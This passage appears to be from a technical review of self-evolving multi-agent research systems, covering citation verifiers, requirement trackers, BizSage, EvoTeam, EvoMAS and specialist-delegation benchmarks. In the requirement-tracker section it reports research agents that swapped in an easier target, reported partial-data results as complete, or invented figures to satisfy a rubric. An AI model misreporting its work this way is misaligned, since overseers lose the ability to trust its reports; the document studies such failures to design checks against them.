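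The 83.4% may slightly overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. Experts set the test labels over several rounds, and in two of them they reviewed DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and could adopt them. But the system also scored 84.6% on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, two older benchmarks whose labels it did not influence. After re-examining the cases where it disagreed with those labels, Huang and colleagues estimate its true accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. These estimates are less reliable, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the score but not lower it.

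To see what this accuracy means in practice, take a report with 100 claims, of which 27 are unsupported. That was the natural rate in the test set, once the errors planted by the researchers are left out. At roughly the error rates in the test, DeepFact-Eval would catch 21 of the 27 and miss 6. It would also flag about 9 of the 73 good claims, so nearly a third of its complaints would be mistaken. (This assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.)

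Checking all 100 claims would cost $116, or $21 in groups of ten, whereas Meta-Team's finished team spent about 91 cents on a whole report. Prices per token tend to fall, and a stronger model raised accuracy to 87.2%. But a specialist that checked every claim this thoroughly would account for most of the team's cost, so a practical verifier has to choose which claims to check.

People find this work hard too. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from reports in their own fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among them, mostly real sentences altered to be false. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so a person's approval is weak evidence that a report's citations are sound. This figure isn't directly comparable with DeepFact-Eval's 83.4%, which covers a different mixture of claims.

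The specialists did much better when they reviewed an agent's verdict together with its evidence. In the first such round, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the specialists reached about 80% after seeing its reasons. They adopted a correct change on 22.4% of the claims, rejected bad advice on 13.3% and followed it on 2.8%. After two more rounds with stronger agents, their accuracy was 90.9%. This suggests that a verifier should send the lead agent the passage and the reasoning behind each complaint, and let the lead agent reject the complaint. Similarly, an agent that reviewed another agent's evidence alongside its own did better than the other had done alone.

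### DeepVerifier: at most three questions

DeepVerifier, from January 2026, limits how much it checks by looking for the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) first studied how a research agent failed. Two annotators compared its unsuccessful runs with human solutions and recorded 555 errors. The most common were problems finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches. Faulty reasoning came next, followed by misunderstood problems, failed actions and running out of steps.

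DeepVerifier uses that list of failures to guide its checks. One agent summarises the run step by step, since a full record averages 8.2 million tokens. It then matches suspicious behaviour to known kinds of failure and writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each tied to a source. For example, if an agent took a researcher's first publication date from a secondary website, a question might be whether the researcher's own publication list contains anything earlier. A second agent looks up the answers. A judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the research agent tries again with specific instructions.

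Wan and colleagues tested this on answers to web questions from GAIA, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. Their percentages correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones:

| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 68 of 90 |
| Without the split into questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 65 of 90 |
| Without looking anything up | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 54 of 90 |

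The last row is the most useful for designing a verifier. A judge that reads only the record of the run catches obvious breakdowns but misses most other errors, so a citation verifier needs to open the sources. The benefit of splitting the work into questions is less clear. Splitting catches ten more wrong answers but rejects seven more right ones. The paper reports a 12-point gain in F1, but only three more of the 90 verdicts are correct.

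When the research agent could retry after each rejection, its accuracy on all of GAIA rose from about 52% to 60.1% after four rounds and ended at about 59% after ten. On XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark, it rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds and ended at 44%. The final figures are fairer because nobody knows in advance which round will be best. GPT-4.1 gained only about 2 to 3 points on GAIA. Wan and colleagues compare the agent with its own first answers, not with an agent that retried without a verifier, so some of these gains may come simply from more attempts.

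### When a verifier spoils a good answer

Accuracy peaks and then falls because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and the research agent replaces it with a wrong one. Wan and colleagues found that corrections of wrong answers outnumbered these new errors at first but declined quickly, while the new errors continued in later rounds.

A little algebra shows when a verifier is worth having. Suppose the lead agent gets a fraction *p* of its answers right. The verifier rejects a fraction *r* of the wrong answers and a fraction *f* of the right ones. After a rejection, the lead agent fixes a wrong answer with probability *g* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. One round of checking then changes accuracy by

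$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r\,g - p\,f\,h$$

DeepVerifier's results give *r* = 30/42, or about 0.71, and *f* = 10/48, or about 0.21. The lead agent in that test was right 53% of the time, so the verifier helps as long as *g* is more than a third of *h*, which is an easy condition to meet. If the lead agent were right 90% of the time and the verifier were no better, the lead agent would have to be at least 2.6 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or the checking would lower accuracy.

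A verifier that helps a weak lead agent can therefore become harmful as that agent improves. The same can happen over repeated rounds on one set of tasks, since the wrong answers that remain are the hardest to fix. A self-evolving team should measure both how many bad answers its verifier catches and how many good ones it damages.

This problem also came up in midastouch, a data-analysis system described in *Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis* (Zhu and Chen, 2026). The system started as a single agent, and a coding agent improved its scaffold by studying failed runs. The resulting team has a lead agent and four specialists: a Planner, a KnowledgeInjector that extracts relevant background, a Verifier, and an AnswerNormalizer that removes unneeded columns from the final table. The Verifier has no correct answer to compare with, so it checks the plan and a compressed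 record of the work for errors. If it rejects an answer, it sends hints to the lead agent, which tries again.

Zhu and Chen list "verifier-induced regressions" among the recurring failures they saw during evolution, but they don't describe a case or count them. These probably happen as described above, when the Verifier rejects a good answer and the lead agent changes it. The finished system scored 0.756 with Qwen3.7-max and 0.765 with a much smaller Qwen model. Zhu and Chen suggest, as one possible explanation, that a stronger model may respond differently to the Verifier's feedback and sometimes do worse as a result, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

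They give no remedy aimed specifically at these regressions, but three general safeguards limit the damage:

- The lead agent has a fixed budget for its loop, so the Verifier can't send it back forever.
- The AnswerNormalizer refuses risky changes. It keeps the original table if it has low confidence in a change, or if a column it would drop looks like something the user asked for.
- The system keeps a change to the scaffold only if the average score on the 50 development tasks stays the same or rises.

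The last safeguard is a real performance gate, which Meta-Team seems to lack. The gate would remove a Verifier that did more harm than good across the 50 tasks, but would keep one that spoiled three correct answers and fixed four wrong ones. Zhu and Chen don't describe a held-out set, and they warn that the system tends to overfit by adding hints that suit particular tasks.

Adding the Verifier and the AnswerNormalizer together raised the score from 0.626 to 0.640. On 50 tasks, that is less than one extra correct answer, and it isn't possible to tell which specialist caused the gain. The Planner, the first specialist the system added, raised the score from 0.359 to 0.527. On this evidence, better planning before the work starts helped far more than checking at the end.

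### How a requirement tracker works

A requirement tracker checks the work against the prompt. It turns the prompt into a list of requirements, keeps the list up to date, and stops the lead agent from submitting while any important requirement is unmet.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks for a comparison of air-source and ground-source heat pumps for a house built before 1920, with yearly running costs, in under 1,500 words and without discussing gas boilers. Partway through the work, the tracker's list might be:

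| Requirement | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compares both kinds of heat pump | A model reads the draft | Done |
| Covers houses built before 1920 | A model reads the draft | Done |
| Gives yearly running costs for both | A model finds both figures | Open: no figure for ground-source |
| Is under 1,500 words | A program counts the words | Open: 1,640 words |
| Doesn't discuss gas boilers | A model reads the draft | Done |

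Each item should be narrow enough to have a clear answer. A draft with only one of the two cost figures would still pass an item that says "covers costs". The tracker also has to recheck finished items after every edit. Adding the missing cost makes the draft longer, and cutting the draft back to 1,500 words may remove the part about older houses.

This rechecking may be the most valuable part of the job, because the revision experiments showed that agents often lose content that already met the rubric when they rewrite a report. A tracker could catch these losses before submission by comparing the new draft with the list, at least for the stated requirements.

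The lead agent shouldn't be able to edit the list freely. Ding and colleagues describe research agents that were asked to reproduce a published result, substituted an easier target and declared the task complete. For instance, an agent might run an experiment on part of the data and report the number as if it came from all of it. Their remedy is to set the measure, the data and the threshold for success before the work begins, and to keep them outside the agent's control. For a research report, the tracker would similarly write the list from the prompt before any searching starts, and change it only if the user changes the requirements.

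A fixed list doesn't prevent fabrication. If an agent invents the running cost of a ground-source heat pump, a tracker that checks only for a figure will mark the item as done. Ding and colleagues make the same point about reproduced experiments, where an invented result can satisfy a rubric and only a record of the run can expose it. The tracker should therefore require a source for each figure or pass the figure to a citation verifier.

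Blocking submission is also risky because some requirements are impossible to meet. In the report on CME Group, the research agent declared a crucial figure unavailable. A strict tracker would have kept it searching until the budget ran out, or pushed it towards making up a number. It's safer to allow a third status that lets the lead agent submit the report if it explains what is missing and what it tried.

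The evidence that requirement trackers improve results is much less direct than the evidence on verifiers. The Verifier in midastouch does part of a tracker's job by checking that the plan meets every requirement in the question and that the analysis applied every constraint. But its small gain also includes the effects of its other checks and of a second specialist. Meta-Team's results don't show whether trackers help, because Hao and colleagues didn't publish a list of its agents.

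### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The scores by axis give a rough upper limit on what a requirement tracker could add. A tracker most directly addresses two axes, explicit requirements and instruction following. If a perfect tracker raised both to 100, and criteria carry about the same weight on every axis, the total scores of the four research systems that the LongCat team compared would rise by about 6 to 9 points. LongCat's own system would gain about 5.6 points and still be about 15 points short of a perfect score. A real tracker would add less, because some explicit criteria require the content to be correct, which a tracker can't ensure by checking that a section exists.

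Sharma and colleagues attributed the failures on ResearchRubrics mainly to missed implicit context and weak reasoning about the material the agents found. In the heat pump example, an informed reader would expect the report to discuss whether an old house first needs insulation or larger radiators. The user didn't ask for this, so it isn't on the list, and a report that leaves it out can pass all five checks. The errors Wan and colleagues catalogued are consistent with this, since misunderstood problems were less common than trouble with sources or reasoning.

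A tracker could also infer unstated requirements that an expert would expect. This would address the axis with the most points to gain, but a wrong inference could send the lead agent to research something the user doesn't want. One compromise is to block submission only for unmet stated requirements and treat the inferred ones as suggestions. Even then, a tracker that runs on the same model as the lead agent may miss the same requirements.

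## Other responses to a weak score: BizSage, EvoTeam and EvoMAS

Adding a specialist is one way to respond to a weak score. BizSage keeps its original agents and improves their instructions. EvoTeam tries to work out whether the fault lies with an agent, a handoff between agents or the team's membership. EvoMAS lets a model redesign the whole team after reading what went wrong.

### BizSage: the same seven agents with new strategies

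*BizSage* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes literature surveys, research ideas and research plans in economics and business. A Planner works out what the user wants, a Retriever finds passages in a library of about 134,000 journal papers, and an Assessor picks the useful ones. A Presenter then writes a draft, a Discussant criticises it and a Chair revises it. A Reviewer scores the result, and a Manager coordinates the other agents.

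The Reviewer gives each output four scores from 1 to 5. For a survey, these are presumably the same four dimensions that the researchers use in their own tests: relevance, coverage, synthesis and grounding, which is about whether the citations are real and support the claims. The system accepts the output only if the total and the lowest score both reach a threshold:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ge S_{\text{pass}} \quad \text{and} \quad \min_k s_k \ge s_{\min}$$

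Wu and colleagues don't give the two thresholds, so suppose they are 15 for the total and 3 for the lowest score. A survey of methods for modelling volatile financial returns gets 5 for relevance, 4 for coverage, 4 for synthesis and 2 for grounding. Its total of 15 passes, but its grounding score fails, so the Reviewer rejects it. If only the total counted, the survey would have passed despite its bad citations.

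The threshold for the lowest score has to be low enough that the threshold for the total still matters. If the lowest score had to be at least 4, the total would always be at least 16, so a threshold of 15 for the total would have no effect.

After rejecting an output, the Reviewer names one agent as responsible and writes feedback for it. In the example, if the Presenter had received the right passages but attached the wrong papers to several claims, the Manager would rerun the process from the Presenter onwards. If the Retriever had never found the right papers, the rerun would start there. Suppose the new draft scores 5, 4, 3 and 4, with the last score for grounding. The Reviewer accepts it even though synthesis has dropped by a point, because the rule only sets a minimum for each dimension and allows a revision to lose quality above it.

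Naming one agent also makes the blame look more certain than it is. GPT-4o blamed the wrong component in about a third of TraceElephant's failed runs. When BizSage blames the wrong agent, it wastes a rerun, and that agent may also learn a lesson from a failure it didn't cause.

That learning happens after a batch of tasks, when the Manager looks for agents the Reviewer has repeatedly blamed. In the example from the system's prompt, five surveys list methods without comparing them. The Manager summarises the pattern in a sentence and writes three possible instructions, such as to add a paragraph comparing each method with at least two alternatives. It tries the instructions on the worst past case and keeps the one that improves the result most. The memory stores this strategy under the agent and the type of weakness, and each agent looks up its own strategies before its next task.

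This is more of a test than Meta-Team's new roles seem to get, but one case is very little evidence. If three useless instructions each had an even chance of beating the old score by luck, at least one would beat it seven times out of eight. The Manager also picks the worst past case, so a rerun would probably score higher even without a better instruction.

### Did BizSage fix its weakest dimension?

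Wu and colleagues ran BizSage for three iterations, using ten development questions in each to refine the strategies. They tested it on 300 other questions, with GPT-4o as an outside judge. The strategy memory was empty in the first iteration, so the change in scores between the first and third iterations reasonably estimates what the strategies added. The table averages the scores over the three kinds of task.

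| Model running BizSage | Grounding, first to third iteration | All other dimensions, first to third iteration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.82 to 3.97 | 3.87 to 4.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.65 to 3.30 | 3.49 to 4.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.72 to 2.97 | 3.34 to 3.47 |

The researchers conclude that self-evolution concentrates on the weakest dimension. The GPT-5.5 results fit this conclusion well, but the others less so. On surveys by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grounding, the weakest dimension, barely rose from 2.92 to 2.96, while synthesis rose from 3.42 to 4.08. Low scores also have more room to rise on a five-point scale, so some of the pattern could appear even if self-evolution didn't target the weakest dimension.

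The grounding scores are doubtful. GPT-4o was given only the question and the output, and didn't look up the cited papers. In a separate audit of 20 outputs from each system, the surveys by the rival system AI-Scientist-v2 contained no citations. Under the rubric, a survey with no verifiable citations should get a 1 for grounding, yet GPT-4o gave AI-Scientist-v2's surveys averages between 2.48 and 3.57, depending on the model that wrote them.

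The audit is better evidence that BizSage's citations are real, since it found no invented ones among the 894 in the 20 surveys. The auditors checked whether each paper existed, whether its details were right and whether its topic was relevant, but not whether it supported the claim it was cited for.

With GPT-5.5, removing the repeated revisions lowered average grounding from 3.97 to 2.60, while removing the Reviewer lowered it only to 3.47. This is odd, because the Reviewer's verdict triggers revisions, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how the system decided when to revise without one. The Discussant mattered most for the other dimensions, whose average fell from 4.20 to 3.79 without it. So a critic that people had included from the start was valuable, although the version without it also did less work on each output.

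Three iterations are too few to show what happens as strategies accumulate. The BizSage paper acknowledges that strategies might contradict one another but doesn't test for this. BizSage also can't add agents, so if the Presenter keeps mixing up its citations despite the strategies it receives, the system can only write it another strategy.

### EvoTeam: separate reviews for separate faults

EvoTeam, by Cao and colleagues, keeps a pool of agents and a library of teams drawn from that pool. When a task arrives, it looks for a team with a suitable division of labour. A team that repaired a software library may therefore also handle an email campaign if both jobs need one agent to analyse, another to act and a third to check. A similar topic alone doesn't justify reusing a team. If no team fits, the system builds a new one from the pool. A Chairman then recruits the smallest group of members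 that can do the job.

After the task, three reviews look at different evidence and can change different things:

| Review | Evidence | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent's reasoning, tool results and files | That agent's short instructions and skills |
| Interaction | What the agents passed to one another | Rules for handoffs within the current team |
| Team | The record of the whole run | The team's possible members and its description |

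The agent review is instructed to make the smallest change that would fix the problem and to leave working behaviour alone. It shouldn't draw a general lesson from one failure unless the record shows a mistake that the agent is likely to repeat. It also shouldn't blame the agent for a bad assignment, a poor handoff or a broken tool. It may change nothing.

Suppose a report has weak citations because a website was down. The agent that tried to open the site did nothing wrong, and telling it to "always consult more sources" would only slow down its later work. If the agent opened the right page but cited a different one, a short instruction might help. If it made the same mistake in several reports, a skill with a procedure for checking links would be reasonable.

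The unmarked word counts in Meta-Team's worked example would fall under the interaction review. EvoTeam would probably write a rule about what the WebSearcher must tell the Planner when it passes on a figure, rather than a rule for every agent. This narrower rule would apply only within that team.

The team review checks whether the available members could do the work the task required. It must not change the membership merely because a task failed, and it needs stronger evidence to drop a member that has been useful before. It can add an agent from the pool but can't create a new one. If the pool has no citation verifier, the closest EvoTeam can come is to teach an existing agent to check citations.

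All of these rules are instructions to a model, which may not follow them. EvoTeam also saves its changes without first testing whether they raise scores, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis can affect later tasks.

### What the narrower changes protect

Cao and colleagues describe a case in which Meta-Team lost much of what it had learned. Its shared profiles of three teammates contained 45, 43 and 31 notes from earlier tasks. The next task was to email a set of students individually, and the team sent 62 emails, but the evaluator rejected the result because the emails failed verification. Meta-Team's review found that it had checked the addresses but not the contents of the sent messages. It then replaced all the notes in each profile with a single new one, which removed advice about analysing code and other work unrelated to email.

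EvoTeam completed the same task and added one rule about checking sent messages. The 198 rules belonging to its six other groups of teams didn't change. The researchers chose this single case to show their system's advantage. Meta-Team deleted its notes only after it had failed, so the deletion doesn't explain that failure, but it does show how a review can do more damage than the mistake it was meant to correct.

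The overall results suggest that this protection matters mainly when tasks vary. When the systems learned from one benchmark at a time, EvoTeam averaged 58.85, about half a point more than Meta-Team. That lead could easily be due to chance, and Meta-Team was almost 6 points ahead on LOCA-Bench. When each system learned from 116 mixed tasks, EvoTeam averaged 59.58 and led by 4 points. More than three quarters of that gap came from GAIA and LOCA-Bench, so a system that only writes research reports might gain less from keeping its teams separate.

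The ablation on mixed tasks supports separating handoff rules from lessons for individual agents. On GAIA, the full system scored 77, compared with 67 without handoff rules and 61 without handoff rules or reusable teams. Agents in this last version could presumably still learn new instructions and skills, yet they scored 11 points below the unevolved team's 72. Lessons from software and office tasks may have made them worse at answering GAIA's questions.

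Hao and colleagues found almost the opposite when they tested Meta-Team on ResearchRubrics, where changes to individual agents mattered most. That system started with one researcher agent and learned from one kind of task, so it had fewer handoffs to improve and less unrelated advice that could hurt its performance.

EvoTeam's handoff rules also didn't help everywhere. Removing them slightly raised the score on LoCoBench's refactoring tasks, from 65.65 to 66.40. On DepMigrate, the full system scored 40.51. Removing the rules lowered the score to 36.71, but removing the reusable teams as well brought it back up to 37.97.

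### EvoMAS: choosing a whole team

*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewrites the team itself. A text file specifies each agent's prompt, model and tools, and which agents report to which. A model called the meta-model reads this file and a record of the team's attempt at a task, then proposes a new version of the file.

EvoMAS does this separately for each task. It starts with a pool of published team designs, including one in which several agents vote and one in which they review one another's work. In the first of two selection stages, the meta-model picks designs that suit the task, based on their descriptions and their results on similar tasks. It tries to choose designs with different strengths, such as one that divides up problems well and one that checks answers well, and adapts them to the new task.

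The chosen teams then attempt the task, and a judge model scores each attempt without seeing the correct answer. Over the next few steps, usually three, the meta-model creates new teams by changing one team or combining two. Each new team attempts the task too. At the end, EvoMAS chooses the team with the highest value of

$$R = M - \beta\,(T + 1000L)$$

where *M* is the judge's score out of 100, *T* is the number of tokens the team used, *L* is the time it took in seconds, and *β* is normally one millionth.

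For example, one team might score 80 with 4 million tokens and 2,000 seconds. Its combined token and time use counts as 6 million, which takes off 6 points and leaves 74. A larger team might score 88 with 12 million tokens and 6,000 seconds. Its combined use counts as 18 million, which leaves 70, so EvoMAS chooses the smaller team. EvoMAS then adds the winning team to the pool and saves a summary of which changes worked in a memory for later tasks.

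Choosing the highest of several scores favours teams that the judge overrated. This was a modest problem on the tasks Hu and colleagues used, where the default judge agreed with the correct result at least 93% of the time. Judges of research reports agree with people much less often, so the same procedure could more easily pick an overrated report over a better one.

### A verifier, a decomposer and fewer planners

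One redesign began with a team of six identical workers and an aggregator that collected their votes. The task was to evaluate logical expressions full of nested negations. Five of the workers misplaced the brackets when they translated an expression into code, so those five reached the same wrong answer. The aggregator was supposed to follow the majority, but it ran the code for the candidate expressions itself and found the right answer.

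The meta-model rated the aggregator's check as more useful than the extra votes, so it replaced the six workers with two solvers and a verifier. The solvers used different randomness settings to make them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. No design in the starting pool had a separate verifier, although some had agents that reviewed one another's answers.

In another task, the team had to calculate *A* + *B* − *C*, where working out the three values took about 60 nested operations with unfamiliar symbols. Each worker defined the symbols correctly but reached its 4,096-token limit partway through the calculation. The meta-model created a decomposer, which divided the calculation into parts without solving any of them. Separate solvers worked out *A*, *B* and *C*, and a combiner did the final sum. Each solver also had a higher limit of 8,192 tokens. The higher limit alone might have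 fixed some of the failures, but Hu and colleagues don't report testing it without the new roles.

Some software teams in the pool had the opposite problem of too many specialised roles. One team passed each job from a product manager to an architect, then to a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The first three wrote long specifications, but only the engineer opened the files and wrote the fix. Two specifications sometimes contradicted each other, and the engineer then wrote a fix that satisfied neither. The meta-model replaced the chain with one planner, two or three workers that each tried to fix the problem, and a judge that picked the best attempt.

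Teams usually shrank in this way. Designs that started with 7 to 19 agents typically ended with 3 to 5, and the remaining agents had more varied jobs.

It isn't clear which part of EvoMAS made these changes. The instructions for changing a team forbid adding or removing agents, and when the meta-model combines two teams, it must copy the whole reporting structure from one of them. Neither operation should be able to turn six workers into two solvers and a verifier. The meta-model may have done this while adapting a design at the start of a task, but the paper doesn't say so.

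EvoMAS can also miss errors that all its teams share. On a sarcasm-detection task, every team in the pool gave the same wrong answer with a coherent justification. The records contained no disagreement for the meta-model to investigate, so changing the team didn't help. A lead agent and a citation verifier would have the same problem if they misread a source in the same way.

### Structure, learning and extra computation

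EvoMAS used about ten times as many tokens per question as a single agent on 460 reasoning problems, and almost 13 times as many on software repairs. To see whether the extra computation explained its results, Hu and colleagues gave a single programming agent a similar token budget. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent fixed 33.6% of 500 software problems in one attempt. It did no better when it kept trying with the same number of tokens as EvoMAS. Picking the best of ten separate attempts raised its score to 37.8%, compared with 42.7% for EvoMAS, and used more tokens than EvoMAS did.

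This is good evidence that the team's structure helped. The result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret because the paper gives two scores for what seems to be the same EvoMAS experiment, 79.1% in the main text and 72.2% in an appendix. A single agent with the same budget scored 71.4%, so most of EvoMAS's advantage disappears if the lower figure is right. All of these models are fairly old now.

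On the reasoning problems, much of the benefit came from what EvoMAS carried over from earlier questions:

| Version, using Qwen3-235B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.6% |
| Redesigns the team for each question but keeps nothing | 40.4% |
| Keeps successful teams | 42.6% |
| Keeps notes on successful changes | 43.7% |
| Keeps both | 49.1% |

EvoMAS's results also depended on the designs in its starting pool. When the pool contained only a single agent, EvoMAS improved it from 36.6% to 40.7%. Starting from three human-made team designs, it reached 49.1%. With an empty pool it reached 33.5%, below the single agent's original score. A lead researcher that starts alone, as in Meta-Team, may therefore gain more from borrowing a design that already works than from redesigning its team.

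Even with this much freedom, the meta-model made about half of its successful changes to prompts. Another 31% changed which model an agent used, and only 18% changed the reporting structure. The proportions varied by task. In object counting, where several agents can count different things at once, 42% of the changes were to the structure. In date and time calculations, 62% were to prompts.

### An instruction, a role or a new structure

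The first step is to find the cause of the weak score. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that a good diagnosis narrows the range of changes worth trying. It may also rule out changing the agents. The instructions in *MANTA* (2026), another system that repairs its own team, include a warning that more agents can't supply data that a source didn't return. The missing figure in the CME Group report is an example of such data.

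Improving an agent's instruction makes sense when the agent had the information, tools and steps it needed but used them badly, especially if it has made the same mistake before. BizSage's results suggest that this can help a lot when the underlying model is strong enough to follow the instruction. Changing an instruction also takes little effort and is easy to undo, so it's usually worth trying first. If one agent had the right information and another never received it, the instruction should cover the handoff between them.

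A new role makes sense when no agent is doing a necessary job and the existing agents can't easily take it on. For example, the lead agent might run out of steps before it can check its citations, or keep attaching the wrong links despite clear instructions. The new agent should have something the others lack, such as a fresh context, its own budget or access to another source. EvoMAS's six workers show that a team may gain little from copies of the same agent. For similar reasons, MANTA's instructions forbid adding agents that would only repeat a search and allow at most one agent to verify the evidence.

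Changing the team's structure makes sense when the agents can do their own jobs but the way they are organized wastes or spoils their work. In the software team, for example, a better engineer would still have received contradictory specifications. Sometimes a small change is enough. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts a reviewer that only suggests changes with one that can require the team to deal with failing tests before it accepts a fix. A larger redesign can break things that used to work, which is one reason *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) requires a trial run in the background before a restructured team goes live.

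One failure can call for more than one of these changes because, as Hao and colleagues note, it may involve an agent, a handoff and the team's coordination all at once. Suppose a lead researcher opens the right pages but cites the wrong ones. The system could first instruct it to save the link beside each fact as it reads. If the citations are still weak on a new set of questions, the system could add a verifier. If the verifier finds the bad links but the lead researcher submits the report anyway, the team needs a rule that the lead researcher must fix or answer each complaint before submitting. A second verifier won't help, since the first already finds the bad links. Making these changes one at a time also makes it easier to tell from later scores which of them worked.

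## Using, keeping and removing new specialists: EvoHarnessBench, ASpec and EvoChamber

Lead agents often don't use a specialist, such as a citation verifier, after it has been added to the system. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) reports that, in tests on office work, several models never called a specialist they needed, even when explicitly prompted to.

The opposite mistake is to call specialists when they aren't needed. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure both mistakes in *MS-Eval*. They judged that 89 of their 166 tasks needed helpers and 77 didn't. The under-delegation rate is the fraction of the 89 that the lead agent tried to do alone, and the over-delegation rate is the fraction of the 77 on which it called helpers. The lead agent delegated too little with general-purpose helpers and too much when it had to call a planner first. Helpers with a named field, such as financial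 markets or academic literature, gave the best balance of the three setups, perhaps because a narrow job description makes it easier to tell when to call an agent. The comparison used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### A roster that grows in stages

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a lead agent handles a growing roster of specialists. The benchmark supplies the specialists, so it measures whether the lead agent can use new ones, not whether it would have created the right ones.

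The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers office work such as customer cases and personnel records, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of professional software. Ke and colleagues grouped the tools by what they act on, with each tool in exactly one group, and made one specialist for each group. For example, one specialist handles user records and another handles incidents. The lead agent has no tools, so it can act on records and files only through the specialists.

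The specialists arrive in stages, starting with the ones that the most tasks need. In the human resources tasks, for example, the roster grows from 6 agents to 9, 12 and 18. Each task enters at the first stage where all its required specialists exist, and does not change afterwards. So if the lead agent solves a task at one stage and fails it later, the cause is either the larger roster or chance.

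Precision and recall can describe a lead agent's choices as well as a judge's verdicts. For a lead agent, precision is the fraction of the specialists it called that the task required, and recall is the fraction of the required specialists that it called. Suppose a task requires the specialists for customers, cases, contracts and email, and the lead agent calls the ones for customers, cases and billing. The task required two of the three specialists it called, so precision is 67%. It called two of the four required specialists, so recall is 50%.

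On the office tasks, a lead agent running on GPT-5 had a precision of about 90% and a recall of 79%, so it seldom called the wrong specialist but quite often left out a necessary one. These tasks require almost six specialists on average. For a task needing six, if omissions were independent, a lead agent with 79% recall would call all of them only about 24% of the time (0.79 to the sixth power). At 88% recall, it would do so 46% of the time.

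A citation verifier may be even easier to leave out than a required specialist in EvoHarnessBench. Skipping one of those specialists normally leaves part of the task undone, but a lead researcher can still submit a complete report without using its verifier.

### Two ways to improve the choice

Ke and colleagues also let the lead agent learn from practice tasks at each stage, using several methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, including *GEPA* (2025) and *Meta-Harness* (2026). *GEPA* has a model read records of past runs, work out in words what went wrong, and propose and test new prompts, combining lessons from the best attempts. *Meta-Harness* can change more than the prompts. According to *HERO* (2026), an agent studies the code, run records and scores of earlier versions of the program around the model, then writes new versions, including the program's memory and the order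 of its calls.

| Office tasks | No adaptation | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 8.8% | 14.9% | 18.5% |
| Share of failures in which the lead agent missed a required specialist | 54% | 47% | 43% |

Across the methods tested, adaptation raised recall from 79% to between 83% and 89%, while precision stayed at about 90%. The lead agent achieved this without calling every agent. With GEPA, it made an average of 7.0 calls per task instead of 8.8, and repeated calls fell from 3.8 to 1.4.

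The gains didn't carry over to Agents' Last Exam. The lead agent passed 4.2% of those tasks without adaptation, 6.3% with GEPA and 3.2% with Meta-Harness, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### When the right specialists still fail

On the office tasks, 78% to 86% of trials failed even when the lead agent reached every required specialist, so better routing alone would have a limited effect. Without adaptation, the lead agent missed a required specialist in about half of all trials (54% of the 91% that failed). If perfect routing had made those trials pass as often as the rest, the pass rate would have risen from 8.8% to between 16% and 20%.

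Another test supports this. Ke and colleagues gave the lead agent a roster containing only the specialists each task required. It passed 6.5% of the office tasks, no better than the 8.8% it passed with the growing roster.

Dividing the tools among specialists may have made the tasks harder. In a different part of the benchmark, a single GPT-5 agent with direct access to tools passed 18.9% of its tasks, which were equal in number and came from the same three business areas. The best adapted team only matched that score. However, the comparison favours the single agent, because it apparently received only the tools relevant to each task.

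Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, show how work goes wrong between a lead agent and its helpers. They asked agents for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. In one version, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, a lead agent without web access could answer from memory or ask a helper that could search. The lead agent with a helper did worse than the single agent in 22 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. For facts too recent to be in the models' training data, the single agents averaged 75% accuracy and the lead agents 64%.

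The lead agents answered 21% of items from memory, and sometimes got them wrong. When they did delegate, three other problems recurred:

- **The lead agent changed the question.** Asked about the book *The Calamity Club*, one told its helper to find the release year of a film with that title.
- **The helper didn't report an obstacle.** One couldn't open the World Bank's website because the site blocked automated visitors. It never mentioned this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that ran into the same block.
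- **The lead agent rejected a correct answer.** A helper found that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead agent thought it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling helpers to report failed searches and forbidding the agents from repeating equivalent queries. Both fixes had limited effect.

A lead researcher could make all of these mistakes with a citation verifier. It might send the verifier only part of the draft, never learn that half the links were behind a paywall, or trust its own memory over the verifier's evidence. The last mistake is hard to prevent with a simple rule, because the lead researcher has to be free to reject false alarms.

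### New specialists and old ones

One might expect lead agents to overlook new specialists more than familiar ones. The results are mixed. Ke and colleagues compared three systems that remember earlier tasks:

| System | Recall of old specialists | Recall of new specialists |
|---|---|---|
| G-Memory | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| DeLM | 87.6% | 89.5% |
| LEGOMem | 72.6% | 80.0% |

With GEPA, the lead agent's recall of newly required specialists rose from 71% to 81% after it practised with each new roster. With Meta-Harness, recall was already about 81% before practice, which made little further difference.

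Calls to the wrong specialist become a clearer problem as the roster grows. On the human resources tasks, the share of G-Memory's calls that went to specialists the task didn't need rose from 5.1% at the first stage to 24.7% at the third. LEGOMem made fewer such calls overall, but it more often failed to call specialists the task needed.

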